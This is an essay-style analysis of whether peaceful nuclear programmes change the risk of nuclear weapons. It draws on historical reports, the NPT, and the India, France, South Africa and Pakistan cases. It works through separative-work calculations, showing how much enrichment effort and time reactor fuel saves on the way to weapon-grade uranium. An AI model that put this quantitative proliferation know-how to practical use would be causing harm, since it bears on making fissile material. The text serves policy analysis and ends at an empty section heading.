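# Do Peaceful Uses of Dual-Use Technology Change the Risk of Weapons Misuse?

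## What does it mean to say that peaceful use leaves the weapons risk unchanged?

A dual-use technology can serve both civil purposes and weapons. Nuclear technology is the standard case. Splitting heavy atoms releases energy that can generate electricity or destroy a city, and some of the same plants, materials and trained people can work towards either. Since 1945 governments have had to decide how freely to let civil nuclear technology spread, and their decisions rest partly on whether they believe peaceful use raises, lowers or does not affect the likelihood of weapons. The no-effect claim is that peaceful use of a technology leaves the probability of its use as a weapon unchanged.

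American officials took up the question within months of Hiroshima. In January 1946 the Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which appointed a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) held that developing atomic energy for peace and developing it for bombs are "interchangeable and interdependent" over much of their course. If a nation promised to run its reactors only for heat and power, other nations would have only its good faith to rely on.

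The board also wrote in the report that atomic weapons rest on "the same industry and the same technology" that raise living standards. Nicholas L. Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, quotes this line in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) as an early statement of the worry about power reactors. The board was making a broader point, that no country could keep the bomb to itself because any advanced industrial economy could learn to make one. The passage on interchangeability is better evidence of what the board thought about civil atomic power.

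The board concluded from this that there would be no prospect of security if nations kept their own atomic industries and merely promised not to make bombs, with inspectors as the only check. A single enrichment plant of the kind then in use might need 300 inspectors. An agency that only inspected would fall behind the technology and fail to recognise new ways of cheating. Worst of all, each nation's suspicion of the others would give it a reason to cheat first. The board therefore proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself, leaving only safe activities to nations. If a country then opened its own uranium mine, that alone would be cause for alarm, whatever it said the uranium was for. The Soviet Union rejected the version that reached the United Nations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) records one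 explanation, that Moscow saw the proposal as an attempt to cement American dominance.

President Dwight Eisenhower presented peaceful use as a way to reduce the weapons risk. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the UN General Assembly in December 1953 (Eisenhower, 1953), he proposed that the leading nuclear powers give uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. One of his stated aims was to "begin to diminish the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles". Material and scientists' time used for power stations are not being used for bombs. He also considered it a great merit that the plan could start without a complete system of worldwide inspection.

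The hope has a weakness, because a government gives up very little if it replaces the uranium it gives away, and Eisenhower told the same audience that the American stockpile was growing daily. But his view and the board's conflict less than they seem to, because he was thinking mainly of existing arsenals and the board of those that other countries might build. One shipment of uranium could make the donor's arsenal slightly smaller and bring the recipient slightly closer to building its own.

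### Materials, plants and reactors

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Each is made by a different process, using equipment that also has civil uses.

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons both start with uranium. When a neutron strikes certain heavy atoms, they split and release energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. Barnard and his colleagues explained that uranium is the only natural substance that can keep such a reaction going. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20% upwards, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. A state that learns to enrich uranium for fuel has therefore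 also acquired the means to enrich it for bombs.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, so an ordinary power reactor inevitably makes some. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive, until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Reprocessing has civil purposes too, such as reducing waste and recycling the plutonium as fuel. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water to slow their neutrons suit plutonium production best, but Miller notes that even light water reactors, by far the most common type of power reactor, produce plutonium that a state could use in a weapon.

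Research reactors, which supply neutrons and make radioactive materials for medicine and experiments, are usually much smaller than the power reactors that generate electricity. In 1946 Barnard and colleagues classed small, low-power reactors as safe because they hold and produce too little fissile material for a bomb. They considered large power reactors marginal, but were willing to call one safe if it ran on "denatured" fuel, meaning fuel mixed with something that spoils it for weapons, and if somebody supervised its design and operation. They classed enrichment plants, plutonium-producing reactors and separation plants as dangerous. But they noted that for every kilowatt from a safe reactor, a dangerous one would have to generate about another kilowatt while making the fuel. They also warned that new methods might make denatured material usable in bombs, and that the line between safe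 and dangerous would shift over time.

From here on, a nuclear energy programme means power reactors in operation or under construction. "Civil nuclear programme" is a broader term that also covers research reactors, training and fuel plants. A country with a research reactor and a small reprocessing laboratory but no power station therefore has a civil programme but no energy programme. Anyone who compares states with and without power reactors will count it among those without, however close it is to building a bomb. The ability to build nuclear weapons fairly soon, without having built them, is called nuclear latency.

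### The treaty bargain

The agency Eisenhower proposed was created in a changed form. Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower* reports that the United Nations approved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956 and that it began work the next year to promote peaceful nuclear power and discourage the spread of weapons. It works against the spread mainly through safeguards. A state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check those accounts against what they find at the plants to detect any diversion to weapons.

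The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, combined the two tasks in one bargain. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes its text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons but undertook in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires these other parties to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, and it bars every party from supplying them with such material, or equipment specially designed for it, unless safeguards apply. Article IV preserves every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, subject to the promises about weapons, and commits all parties to help with the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge.

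This arrangement, in which nations own the dangerous plants and inspectors watch them, is very nearly the system that Acheson's consultants unanimously judged hopeless in the 1946 report. The signatories accepted that civil technology would spread and relied on promises and inspection to contain the weapons risk that came with it. Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, so it leaves open exactly what a state has a right to. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran's foreign minister has asserted a "right to enrichment" while President Trump has sought a ban on enrichment in any deal. Under Article X, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and it keeps whatever plants and skills it gained as a member.

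The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026) explains that this number includes North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal remains legally contested. Israel, India and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, are outside the treaty, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) notes. In May 2026 the parties ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed document, and the last dispute was over Iran.

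Iran is also the clearest current case of one half of the bargain continuing after the other has lapsed. In July 2025, after American and Israeli strikes on its nuclear sites, its president signed a law suspending inspectors' access. By February 2026, the IAEA's director-general was reporting that the location and condition of more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60% remained unknown. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) warned that inspectors might permanently lose track of Iran's material. Yet Iran had not left the treaty. One analyst told the broadcaster DW that staying in while limiting inspections serves Tehran better than leaving, because leaving would amount to an open declaration of intent.

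Artificial intelligence raises the same question about peaceful use. Hatz describes AI as dual-use, like nuclear technology, but general-purpose, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. A general-purpose AI model can do many different civil or military tasks without being rebuilt for each one. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor users and cut them off. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anyone with the hardware. Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. If someone would succeed 2% of the time with textbooks and a search engine, and 3% of the time with a model as well, the model's uplift is one percentage point.

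### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that nuclear power "makes no difference" to the risk of nuclear weapons can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The remark may mean that civil use has no link, direct or indirect, to weapons. A country that closed its whole civil programme would then be no closer to a bomb and no further from one. This is easy to accept for the radioactive tracers that doctors and biologists use, which the 1946 board saw no reason to restrict. It is very hard to accept for enrichment and reprocessing, because the same plants can produce fissile material, the ingredient a bomb-maker most needs.

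The claim may instead mean that peaceful use raises the weapons risk in some ways and lowers it in others by about the same amount, so the total barely changes. Miller comes close to this position. He grants that a nuclear energy programme increases a state's technical capacity to build weapons, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. He attributes most of this restraint to governments that feared the spread of reactors and acted on that fear, partly preventing what they had predicted. He concludes that people overstate the link between energy and weapons, which is a weaker claim than saying that the effects sum to zero.

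Or the speaker may be weighing benefits against dangers and finding the benefits too small. Barnard and colleagues reported, and rejected, a serious suggestion that the harmful uses outweighed the good ones so heavily that governments should suppress the field and outlaw further research. A person can believe that good uses never make up for bad ones and hold any opinion on whether reactors make bombs more likely, because the belief is about how to count benefits, not about what reactors cause. If reactors do not change the weapons risk, the belief also loses much of its force as a reason against them, because the danger would be just as great without them.

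Both causal claims compare the chance that a state with a civil nuclear programme will use a nuclear weapon with the chance that the same state would have done so without the programme. Nobody can observe both cases, so the statistical studies have to compare different states. States that choose to build reactors may differ from the rest in wealth, industry or enemies.

### The risk as a chain

For one state over a fixed period, say twenty years, the risk divides into steps:

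P(use) = P(pursuit) × P(acquisition given pursuit) × P(use given acquisition)

Pursuit means taking serious steps towards nuclear weapons, and acquisition means having them. Proliferation covers both. The equation is exact if a state can use only weapons it has acquired, and acquire only weapons it has pursued. It therefore does not cover weapons that a state inherits or receives from an ally.

The effects of a civil nuclear programme can cancel out, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that without a civil programme a state has a 4% chance of pursuing a nuclear weapon, a 25% chance of getting one if it tries, and a 1% chance of using it once it has it. With a civil programme, its leaders expect that inspectors would catch them and foreign suppliers would cut them off if they pursued a weapon, so the chance of pursuit falls to 2%. If they try anyway, their trained engineers and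 working plants raise the chance of success to 50%.

| Invented case | Pursuit | Acquisition given pursuit | Use given acquisition | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No civil programme | 4% | 25% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Civil programme | 2% | 50% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Civil programme, weaker restraint | 3% | 50% | 1% | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Civil programme, no restraint | 4% | 50% | 1% | 2 in 10,000 |

The product is the same in the top two rows, although one of its three factors has halved and another has doubled. Three researchers could therefore study many states like this one and disagree without any of them making a mistake. If one counted the states that began weapons programmes, civil technology would seem to halve the danger. If another measured what share of those states succeeded, civil technology would seem to double it. A third who counted nuclear arsenals would find no difference, since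 4% of 25% and 2% of 50% are both 1%.

If one factor doubles, another must halve to keep the risk unchanged, and nothing in physics or politics guarantees that it will. If pursuit falls only to 3%, the risk of use rises by half. Miller's account gives some reason to expect the two effects to move together, because more capability attracts more policing, but no reason to expect them to match exactly.

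The bottom row shows the practical difference between "no link" and "links that cancel". If civil technology had no connection with weapons, a government could drop safeguards on it without changing the risk. In the invented case, removing whatever kept pursuit of weapons down doubles the risk. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the unchanged total in the top two rows that safeguards are a waste of money.

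The example also assumes that the chance of use given acquisition stays at 1%. The equation covers one state at a time, but states react to each other. Acheson's consultants thought that one nation's suspicion of another was a strong incentive to begin secret weapons work. If a neighbour without a civil programme starts at the same 4%, 25% and 1%, and alarm at the new reactors raises its chance of pursuit from 4% to 6%, the risk that it uses a weapon rises from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000, even though the risk from the state that built the reactors has not changed.

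## How can a civil nuclear programme bring a state closer to the bomb?

In the invented example, a civil programme doubled the chance that a state trying to build a weapon would succeed, from 25% to 50%. Critics of nuclear power think real programmes do something like this, and Miller sorts their reasons into three groups. A programme can supply the means to make a weapon, create a motive for making one, or give political cover for buying what a weapon needs. The means make a state that tries more likely to succeed, and may also tempt a government to try by making the weapon cheaper. A motive affects only whether the government tries. Political cover mostly helps later, when the state is importing equipment and wants its suppliers to believe the equipment has another purpose.

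Victor Gilinsky, who sat on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1970s, wrote in 1978 that nuclear energy programmes offer "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". He thus ranked the civil route above every other, including a secret programme built only for weapons. Even if that ranking is wrong, a civil programme may still help a state build a bomb.

### Trained people and working plants

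In a 1983 article, the physicist John Holdren, later President Obama's science adviser, argued that a nuclear power programme helps give a state the means to build a bomb. Even in its early stages, he said, the programme gathers people with the skills a weapons programme needs and makes them into a working team. It also has to obtain fissionable material, in small amounts for a research reactor and in large amounts for power stations. Often it includes the plants that turn this material into something a weapon could use. A country that starts without those plants can add them more easily later, because it already has the staff and the fuel. *Nonproliferation is a disguised antinuclear energy effort*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, reprints long extracts from Holdren's article in order to attack them.

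The blogger replies that Holdren really wanted to stop nuclear power. Holdren did recommend promoting other energy sources, because he thought treaties, security guarantees and export controls would not be enough. But his aims don't affect whether a reactor chemist knows how to separate plutonium.

Civil nuclear work teaches only some of the skills needed to build a bomb. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1996) describes how India's atomic scientists had to ally with defence laboratories in the early 1970s to get explosive lenses, the precisely shaped charges that compress a bomb's core. Running reactors does not teach anyone to make these lenses. A civil programme helps most with fissile material, which is usually the slowest and most expensive part of a first bomb.

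### From reactor fuel to bomb uranium

Enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel, at 4.5% uranium-235, takes most of the effort needed to reach bomb material at 90%. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. A plant that kept all seven would have to remove about 844 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4.5%, and then only about 148 more to reach 90%.

Real plants do lose some uranium-235 in their waste, so engineers use a more exact measure called separative work. It depends on V, which is zero for an even mixture of the two forms of uranium and rises as the mixture approaches either pure form. If x is the share of uranium-235,

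V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Work = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

Here F is the mass of uranium that goes in, P is the mass of enriched product and W is the mass of waste, each with its own share of uranium-235. No uranium disappears, so F = P + W, and the same balance holds for the uranium-235 alone. If the masses are in kilograms, the result is in separative work units.

Uranium enriched for reactor fuel has already had most of the work done that is needed to enrich it to 90%. Making 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) takes 218 kg of feed and 193 separative work units if 0.3% is left in the waste. Starting from 4.5% fuel, with the same waste level, takes only 21 kg of feed and 60 units. Making the fuel therefore accounts for 133 of the 193 units, or 69%. The usual figure of about three quarters assumes that the second stage, from fuel to 90%, leaves 0.711%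 in its waste and that the plant reuses this waste as natural uranium, which raises the share to 76%.

| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in the waste | Feed per kg of 90% uranium | Work per kg | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 218 kg | 193 units | none |
| 4.5% fuel | 0.3% | 21 kg | 60 units | 69% |
| 4.5% fuel | 0.711% | 24 kg | 46 units | 76% |
| 4.5% fuel | 1.2% | 27 kg | 38 units | 80% |

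The bottom row shows what a state in a hurry might do. If it has plenty of fuel, it can leave more uranium-235 in the waste and finish sooner. *Nuclear Power and Weapons* (Gilinsky, 2011) seems to assume this approach when it puts the saving at "as much as a factor of five". The formula gives the same figure when the waste contains about 1.2% uranium-235.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimates that a first-generation weapon needs about 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. An enrichment plant that would take a year to make this from natural uranium would take about sixteen weeks if it started with fuel containing 4.5% uranium-235 and left 0.3% in the waste, or about ten weeks if it left more. It would use between 530 and 680 kg of fuel. According to lecture slides by Gilinsky, one power reactor consumes roughly 15 tonnes a year, so the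 bomb would take less than 5% of a single reactor's annual supply. According to the same slides, an enrichment plant just big enough to fuel one reactor could produce about a third of a tonne of highly enriched uranium a year from natural uranium, enough for about 13 bombs at 25 kg each, or about a tonne from 3.5% fuel, enough for about 40.

A state still needs an enrichment plant to do any of this, and it must turn the solid fuel back into a gas before inspectors notice that fuel is missing. Fresh reactor fuel gives a head start to a country that can enrich uranium, openly or in secret. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe this fuel as "a high barrier" to proliferation because it is so dilute, which is true for a country that can only buy its fuel.

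IEER (2005), a research group critical of nuclear power, points out that all five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have enriched uranium for both weapons and commercial fuel. But this is poor evidence that fuel plants lead to bombs. The United States, for example, built its enrichment complex for weapons and only later used it to make fuel.

### Plutonium in used fuel

A state with power reactors can possess plutonium without enriching anything. A typical light water reactor makes about 200 kg a year, according to Gilinsky. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as a significant quantity, roughly what a state would need for one bomb after allowing for losses in manufacture. One reactor therefore makes about 25 significant quantities a year. The Nagasaki bomb contained only 6 kg, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cutting Off Nuclear Weapons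 Production at the Source* (1985).

Plutonium makes up only about 1% of the used fuel, so to get 8 kg a state must cut up and dissolve about 800 kg of fuel behind heavy shielding. Reprocessing therefore matters more to the weapons risk than the reactor does. Once a state has separated and stored the plutonium, the remaining steps to a bomb could be quick, and inspectors who found some missing might have very little time to raise the alarm.

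In 1976 President Gerald Ford argued that nuclear power should go ahead without reprocessing until the world could control the risks. Some of his critics in the nuclear industry responded with a design for a small, "quick and dirty" reprocessing plant. They argued that banning commercial reprocessing plants was useless because a country with reactors could build a small one quickly and in secret. Gilinsky argues that, if they were right, a reactor is dangerous even in a country with no reprocessing industry, because the used fuel is already there and the plant could follow quickly. His argument depends on how quickly and secretly a country could really build the plant, which the design alone does not establish.

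The other dispute is about the plutonium's quality. Bomb designers want plutonium-239. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. A stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the explosives have fully compressed the core, and the bomb then blows itself apart with much less force than intended. A table by the National Academies gives 340 neutrons per gram per second for reactor-grade plutonium and 52 for weapon-grade. Reactor-grade plutonium also gives off 14 watts of heat per kilogram, compared with 2.5 for weapon-grade, so an 8 kg core surrounded by explosives would produce about as much heat as an old 100-watt light bulb.

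These difficulties complicate a designer's work, but American weapons laboratories told other governments in 1976 that plutonium from power stations could still be used in weapons, as Gilinsky recounts. For years the difficulties had encouraged the belief that it was useless for that purpose, which the 1946 board had hoped would be true of the denatured fuel it proposed. An operator can also avoid most of the problem by taking the fuel out early, although unusually frequent shutdowns would be hard to hide. In the 1980s the US government itself intended to buy a commercial light water reactor to make plutonium for weapons.

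### Cheaper weapons and a nuclear lobby

A civil nuclear programme can strengthen a state's motive to build a bomb by making one easier to build. In a passage that Miller quotes, Holdren argued that civil facilities may be an "irresistible temptation" to a state whose fears would not have justified starting from nothing. This can only be true of states with moderate fears, because a government with no serious enemy will not want a bomb even if it is easy to build, and one that fears for its survival will make whatever effort is needed. A civil programme could lead a state between these extremes to build a bomb, even years after it started the programme for entirely peaceful reasons.

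Sagan writes that most policymakers and scholars assume states build nuclear weapons to meet military threats. He thinks this leaves out people who gain from a weapons programme whether or not the country does. One such group is the nuclear energy establishment, meaning the officials of state laboratories and civil reactors. On this view, weapons programmes are "solutions looking for a problem". Scientists like the work because it is technically exciting and brings in money and prestige. They look for allies in the armed forces, and together they persuade politicians that the threat is large and the cost small.

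Another version of the argument is that building up nuclear skills itself pushes a state towards the bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann (2008), in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, develops an older form of this idea, called technological momentum. According to this idea, foreign help with civil technology creates a bureaucracy and expertise, and people who have both begin to explore nuclear explosives. Fuhrmann also tests the idea statistically, and argues that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, contributes to proliferation.

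Many nuclear establishments have never produced a bomb, which is a difficulty for both. By Sagan's count, 57 states were running or building power or research reactors in the mid-1990s, and about thirty had the industry and expertise for a crash weapons programme, but only a handful had weapons. He concedes that nobody has a good theory of when a pro-bomb coalition forms and wins. An atomic energy commission may well push an undecided government into building a bomb, but something else must explain why the government was undecided.

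### Political cover

A state that imports an enrichment plant without owning or planning a reactor would find the purchase hard to justify. If it has a nuclear power programme, it can say that it wants to make its own fuel. Holdren called this a "legitimating cover" for activities that would otherwise plainly be for weapons, and Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the excuse legal weight. Iran has relied on it. Other governments may still suspect the truth, but the cover makes it harder for them to agree on a response, and the delay helps a state that needs only a few more years to build a bomb.

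Civilian cover works best for equipment that has an innocent use, as much of it does. Fuhrmann gives the example of the lithotripter, a hospital machine that breaks up kidney stones with a jolt of electricity. The jolt comes from a precise electronic switch that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq was under a United Nations embargo that still allowed it to buy medical equipment. It bought several lithotripters and asked for 120 extra switches as spare parts. Germany authorised the export of the machines, but Iraq never received the spares.

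The example also counts against the most sweeping claim about nuclear power. Lovins, Lovins and Ross (1980) argued in *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs* that an effective policy against proliferation was impossible while countries remained committed to nuclear power, and might become possible if they gave it up. A reprocessing plant would be harder to explain in a world without power reactors. But Iraq used hospitals as its excuse, and a state could still do that if nuclear power were abandoned.

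The nuclear industry usually replies that past weapons programmes did not grow out of power programmes. Gilinsky thinks opportunity matters more than this history, because a state that means to cheat wants as little time as possible between being noticed and having a bomb, and so will take its material from wherever it is easiest to get. He mentions the Indian power reactors that a 2006 agreement with the United States left inside India's weapons complex, and American power reactors that make tritium for warheads. Both countries already had weapons, so his examples are evidence that power reactors can serve an existing arsenal. Finding out whether reactors lead to one requires looking at countries before they had the bomb.

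### India

India's atomic programme began as a civil one, with a great deal of foreign help. Canada supplied a research reactor called CIRUS under a 1956 agreement, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised both countries that it would use what it received only for peaceful purposes. The United States also trained Indian scientists in reprocessing at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and those scientists became the core of India's own reprocessing effort. CIRUS could make roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and India used some of its plutonium in the nuclear device it exploded on 18 May 1974.

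India called this a peaceful nuclear explosion. The phrase was already in use elsewhere. Engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union had proposed using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours or to release natural gas, and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises to share any benefits with parties without nuclear weapons. But a device built to dig a harbour uses the same technology as a bomb and could be used as one. The treaty therefore forbids parties without nuclear weapons to make any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, but India had not signed it. In *Plutonium, proliferation, and policy*, a speech published in 1977, Commissioner Gilinsky argued that rules for nuclear trade should not distinguish between military and non-military explosives.

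India's civil programme almost certainly supplied the means and the cover for its bomb, and Sagan thinks it also supplied much of the motive. India fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb in 1964. If fear of China had driven the decision, India should have rushed to build a weapon or looked for a nuclear protector. It did neither consistently, although American intelligence thought India could test a bomb within a few years. Indian officials disagreed about whether to build one. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri was opposed, partly because of estimates that a bomb would cost $42–84 million. Homi Bhabha, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that India could have one in eighteen months, and an arsenal of fifty for less than $21 million.

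Bhabha's cost estimate left out reactors, separation plants and the other work that the scientists would have to give up. Sagan rightly treats it as wildly optimistic. It also illustrates the price effect that Holdren described, because the civil programme had already built some of what Bhabha left out. Shastri compromised and allowed secret work towards a peaceful nuclear explosion.

The next head of the commission, Vikram Sarabhai, stopped that work. After he died in 1971, scientists who favoured a bomb lobbied Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, and she approved a test. Only a small circle of advisers and scientists took part in the decision. The defence minister heard about it ten days before the explosion and the foreign minister two days before. Gandhi was in political trouble at home, and her support rose by a third in the month after the test.

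Sagan says that this does not prove his case, because Gandhi never explained her decision. Biscoe (1985), in a thesis on the 1974 test, tried three theories of decision-making and found each only partly useful. Sarabhai ran the same bureaucracy as Bhabha but used his position to block the bomb, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that nuclear bureaucracies naturally want one. Most likely, the civil programme made the Indian bomb easier to build and hid it, and people within the programme helped bring about the decision in the form it took. Without the tension with China, their case for a bomb would have been much weaker.

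The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a research reactor, although *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* lists India among countries that made bombs with their "peaceful" nuclear power plants. India is therefore strong evidence about civil nuclear programmes in the broad sense, which includes research reactors, but much weaker evidence about nuclear energy programmes.

### France

France is a better example of a link between power reactors and the bomb. In 1952 the French parliament approved a five-year atomic energy plan that paid for reactors at Marcoule and a plant to separate their plutonium. The reactors used graphite as a moderator and gas as a coolant, and were good for making plutonium. They ran on natural uranium, which suited France because it had no enrichment plant. They could also generate electricity, although the first one produced less than it consumed. Officially,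 the plutonium was for a later generation of civil reactors.

The idea of technological momentum goes back to Lawrence Scheinman's 1965 history of French atomic policy in the 1950s. In 1952 the French parliament voted down a Communist amendment that would have ruled out a bomb, though it did not vote to build one. Over the next few years, short-lived governments put off the decision while officials in the atomic energy commission and the army moved ahead with the work. No prime minister formally ordered preparations for a test until Félix Gaillard did so in 1958, and France exploded its first device in February 1960.

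The usual security explanation, as Sagan summarises it, is that France feared the Soviet Union and doubted that the United States would defend Paris once Soviet weapons could reach American cities. This explains why successive French governments were interested in a bomb, but it explains less well why the plutonium was ready by the time one of them decided to build it. The civil programme clearly made the French bomb easier to build, and for several years it hid how far the work had gone, from the French public as much as from other countries. But some of the people who chose the reactors at Marcoule had weapons in mind from the start, so it would be misleading to describe the site as a civil project that happened to lead to a bomb.

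### South Africa

South Africa had large uranium deposits and wanted to sell the uranium in enriched form, which fetches a higher price. In 1970 Prime Minister John Vorster announced that the country's scientists had developed their own enrichment process and that its purpose was peaceful. South Africa built a pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria. In 1971 the mining minister approved research on peaceful nuclear explosives, on the grounds that they might be useful in mining. The pilot plant later made the highly enriched uranium for six bombs.

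President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that South Africa had built the weapons because of Soviet expansion in southern Africa, above all the arrival of Cuban forces in Angola from 1975, and because it could not count on outside help. On this account, the threat arose after the enrichment project began. South Africa already had most of a route to the bomb when its leaders decided they needed one, which is the sequence Holdren warned about.

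Sagan notes that leaders like to explain their choices as serving the national interest, and that historians too easily find a threat to match each decision after the event. It is also hard to know what Vorster's government intended in 1970, since an honest government and a dishonest one would both have given an energy justification. The civil purpose certainly hid the weapons work and made it easier. It may also have caused the decision to build weapons, but this is unproven. The programme's end fits the security explanation well, because the government halted the weapons work in 1989 as the Cold War ended and destroyed the weapons in 1991, even though it still had a working civil industry and a nuclear bureaucracy.

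The dangerous part of South Africa's civil nuclear programme was the fuel plant. The country did not operate a power reactor until 1984, several years after it began building bombs.

### Pakistan

In Pakistan the decision to seek the bomb clearly came first. *Nuclear Proliferation Today* (Spector, 1984) dates active work on nuclear arms to 1972 at the latest, soon after Pakistan lost a war with India and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. India's 1974 test added urgency. Pakistan had a small civil programme, including one Canadian power reactor, and tried to buy a large reprocessing plant from France, saying it was for civil use. France backed out under American pressure.

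Pakistan built its bomb with the help of knowledge from other countries' civil nuclear programme. Urenco, a company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, enriches uranium for power stations with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch Urenco subcontractor from 1972. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with knowledge of Urenco's centrifuge designs and of the firms that supplied the parts, and later led the enrichment project at Kahuta.

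The European fuel industry made a bomb much easier for Pakistan to build, though it did not cause Pakistan to want one. Many of the parts that Pakistan bought from European firms also had ordinary industrial uses, which helped disguise their purpose. Comparing states with and without reactors of their own would miss most of this, because Pakistan's one power reactor contributed little to its first bombs, and the Netherlands, where the knowledge came from, never built a bomb.

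## How can a civil nuclear programme hold a state back from the bomb?

Pakistan said it wanted to buy a French reprocessing plant for civil use. American officials doubted this because they saw no need for an industrial-scale plant in a country with one small power reactor, and the claim drew attention to the weapons programme it was meant to hide.

Miller thinks a nuclear energy programme often holds back a state that wants nuclear weapons, because it exposes the state to foreign scrutiny and to the threat of losing imported fuel and equipment.

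### More for outsiders to watch

An energy programme regularly buys material and equipment from foreign firms, and each purchase gives an intelligence agency a chance to gather information or place an informant. Its reactors, research centres and scientists are easy to identify. Most of its plants are also under safeguards, either because the country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or because its suppliers insist on them.

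Enrichment and reprocessing attract the most suspicion. Neither makes much economic sense for a country with only a few reactors, so a plan to build such a plant is itself a warning. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to import this technology, and all said it was for energy. According to Miller, the United States objected every time and always managed at least to block part of the trade or tighten the safeguards. The "legitimating cover" that Holdren described is weaker than it looks, because a state with power reactors must justify an enrichment plant to officials who have already heard the same explanation from other states.

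### Fuel from abroad

A government that imports its reactor fuel can lose its supply if the suppliers discover a weapons programme, and it arouses suspicion if it decides to enrich its own fuel instead. In 2017, when Miller published his article, 31 countries had working power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the common light water type. Firms from five countries (the United States, China, France, Russia and South Korea) designed and built most new reactors. All five, and all but one of the 12 fuel-making countries, belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. Its guidelines call for safeguards on exports and a promise of peaceful use.

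American officials saw early that this dependence could be useful. In a 1957 report, the National Security Council argued that America's lead in civil nuclear technology would help win acceptance for safeguards. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the buyer's nuclear plants, including those it had not supplied, and the Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. The Soviet Union used fuel supplies to control its allies' programmes, and took back the spent fuel.

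The two restraints depend on each other. Suppose a government compares what a bomb is worth to it with what it expects to pay:

Expected cost = cost of building + (chance of discovery × cost of sanctions)

In the invented figures below, the bomb is worth 100 units to the government.

| Invented case | Cost of building | Chance of discovery | Cost of sanctions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
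| No energy programme | 60 | 30% | 50 | 75 |
| Energy programme | 40 | 70% | 100 | 110 |
| Energy programme, suppliers keep selling | 40 | 70% | 50 | 75 |
| Energy programme, no sanctions at all | 40 | 70% | 0 | 40 |

Only the second government has a reason to stop. Its reactors have made the bomb cheaper to build, but they have also raised the chance of discovery and doubled what the government would lose if caught. If the nuclear suppliers keep selling after the discovery, the expected cost falls back to 75, the same as for a state with no reactors. If nobody imposes sanctions, discovery carries no penalty, and the energy programme has only made the bomb cheaper.

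### What American intelligence got wrong

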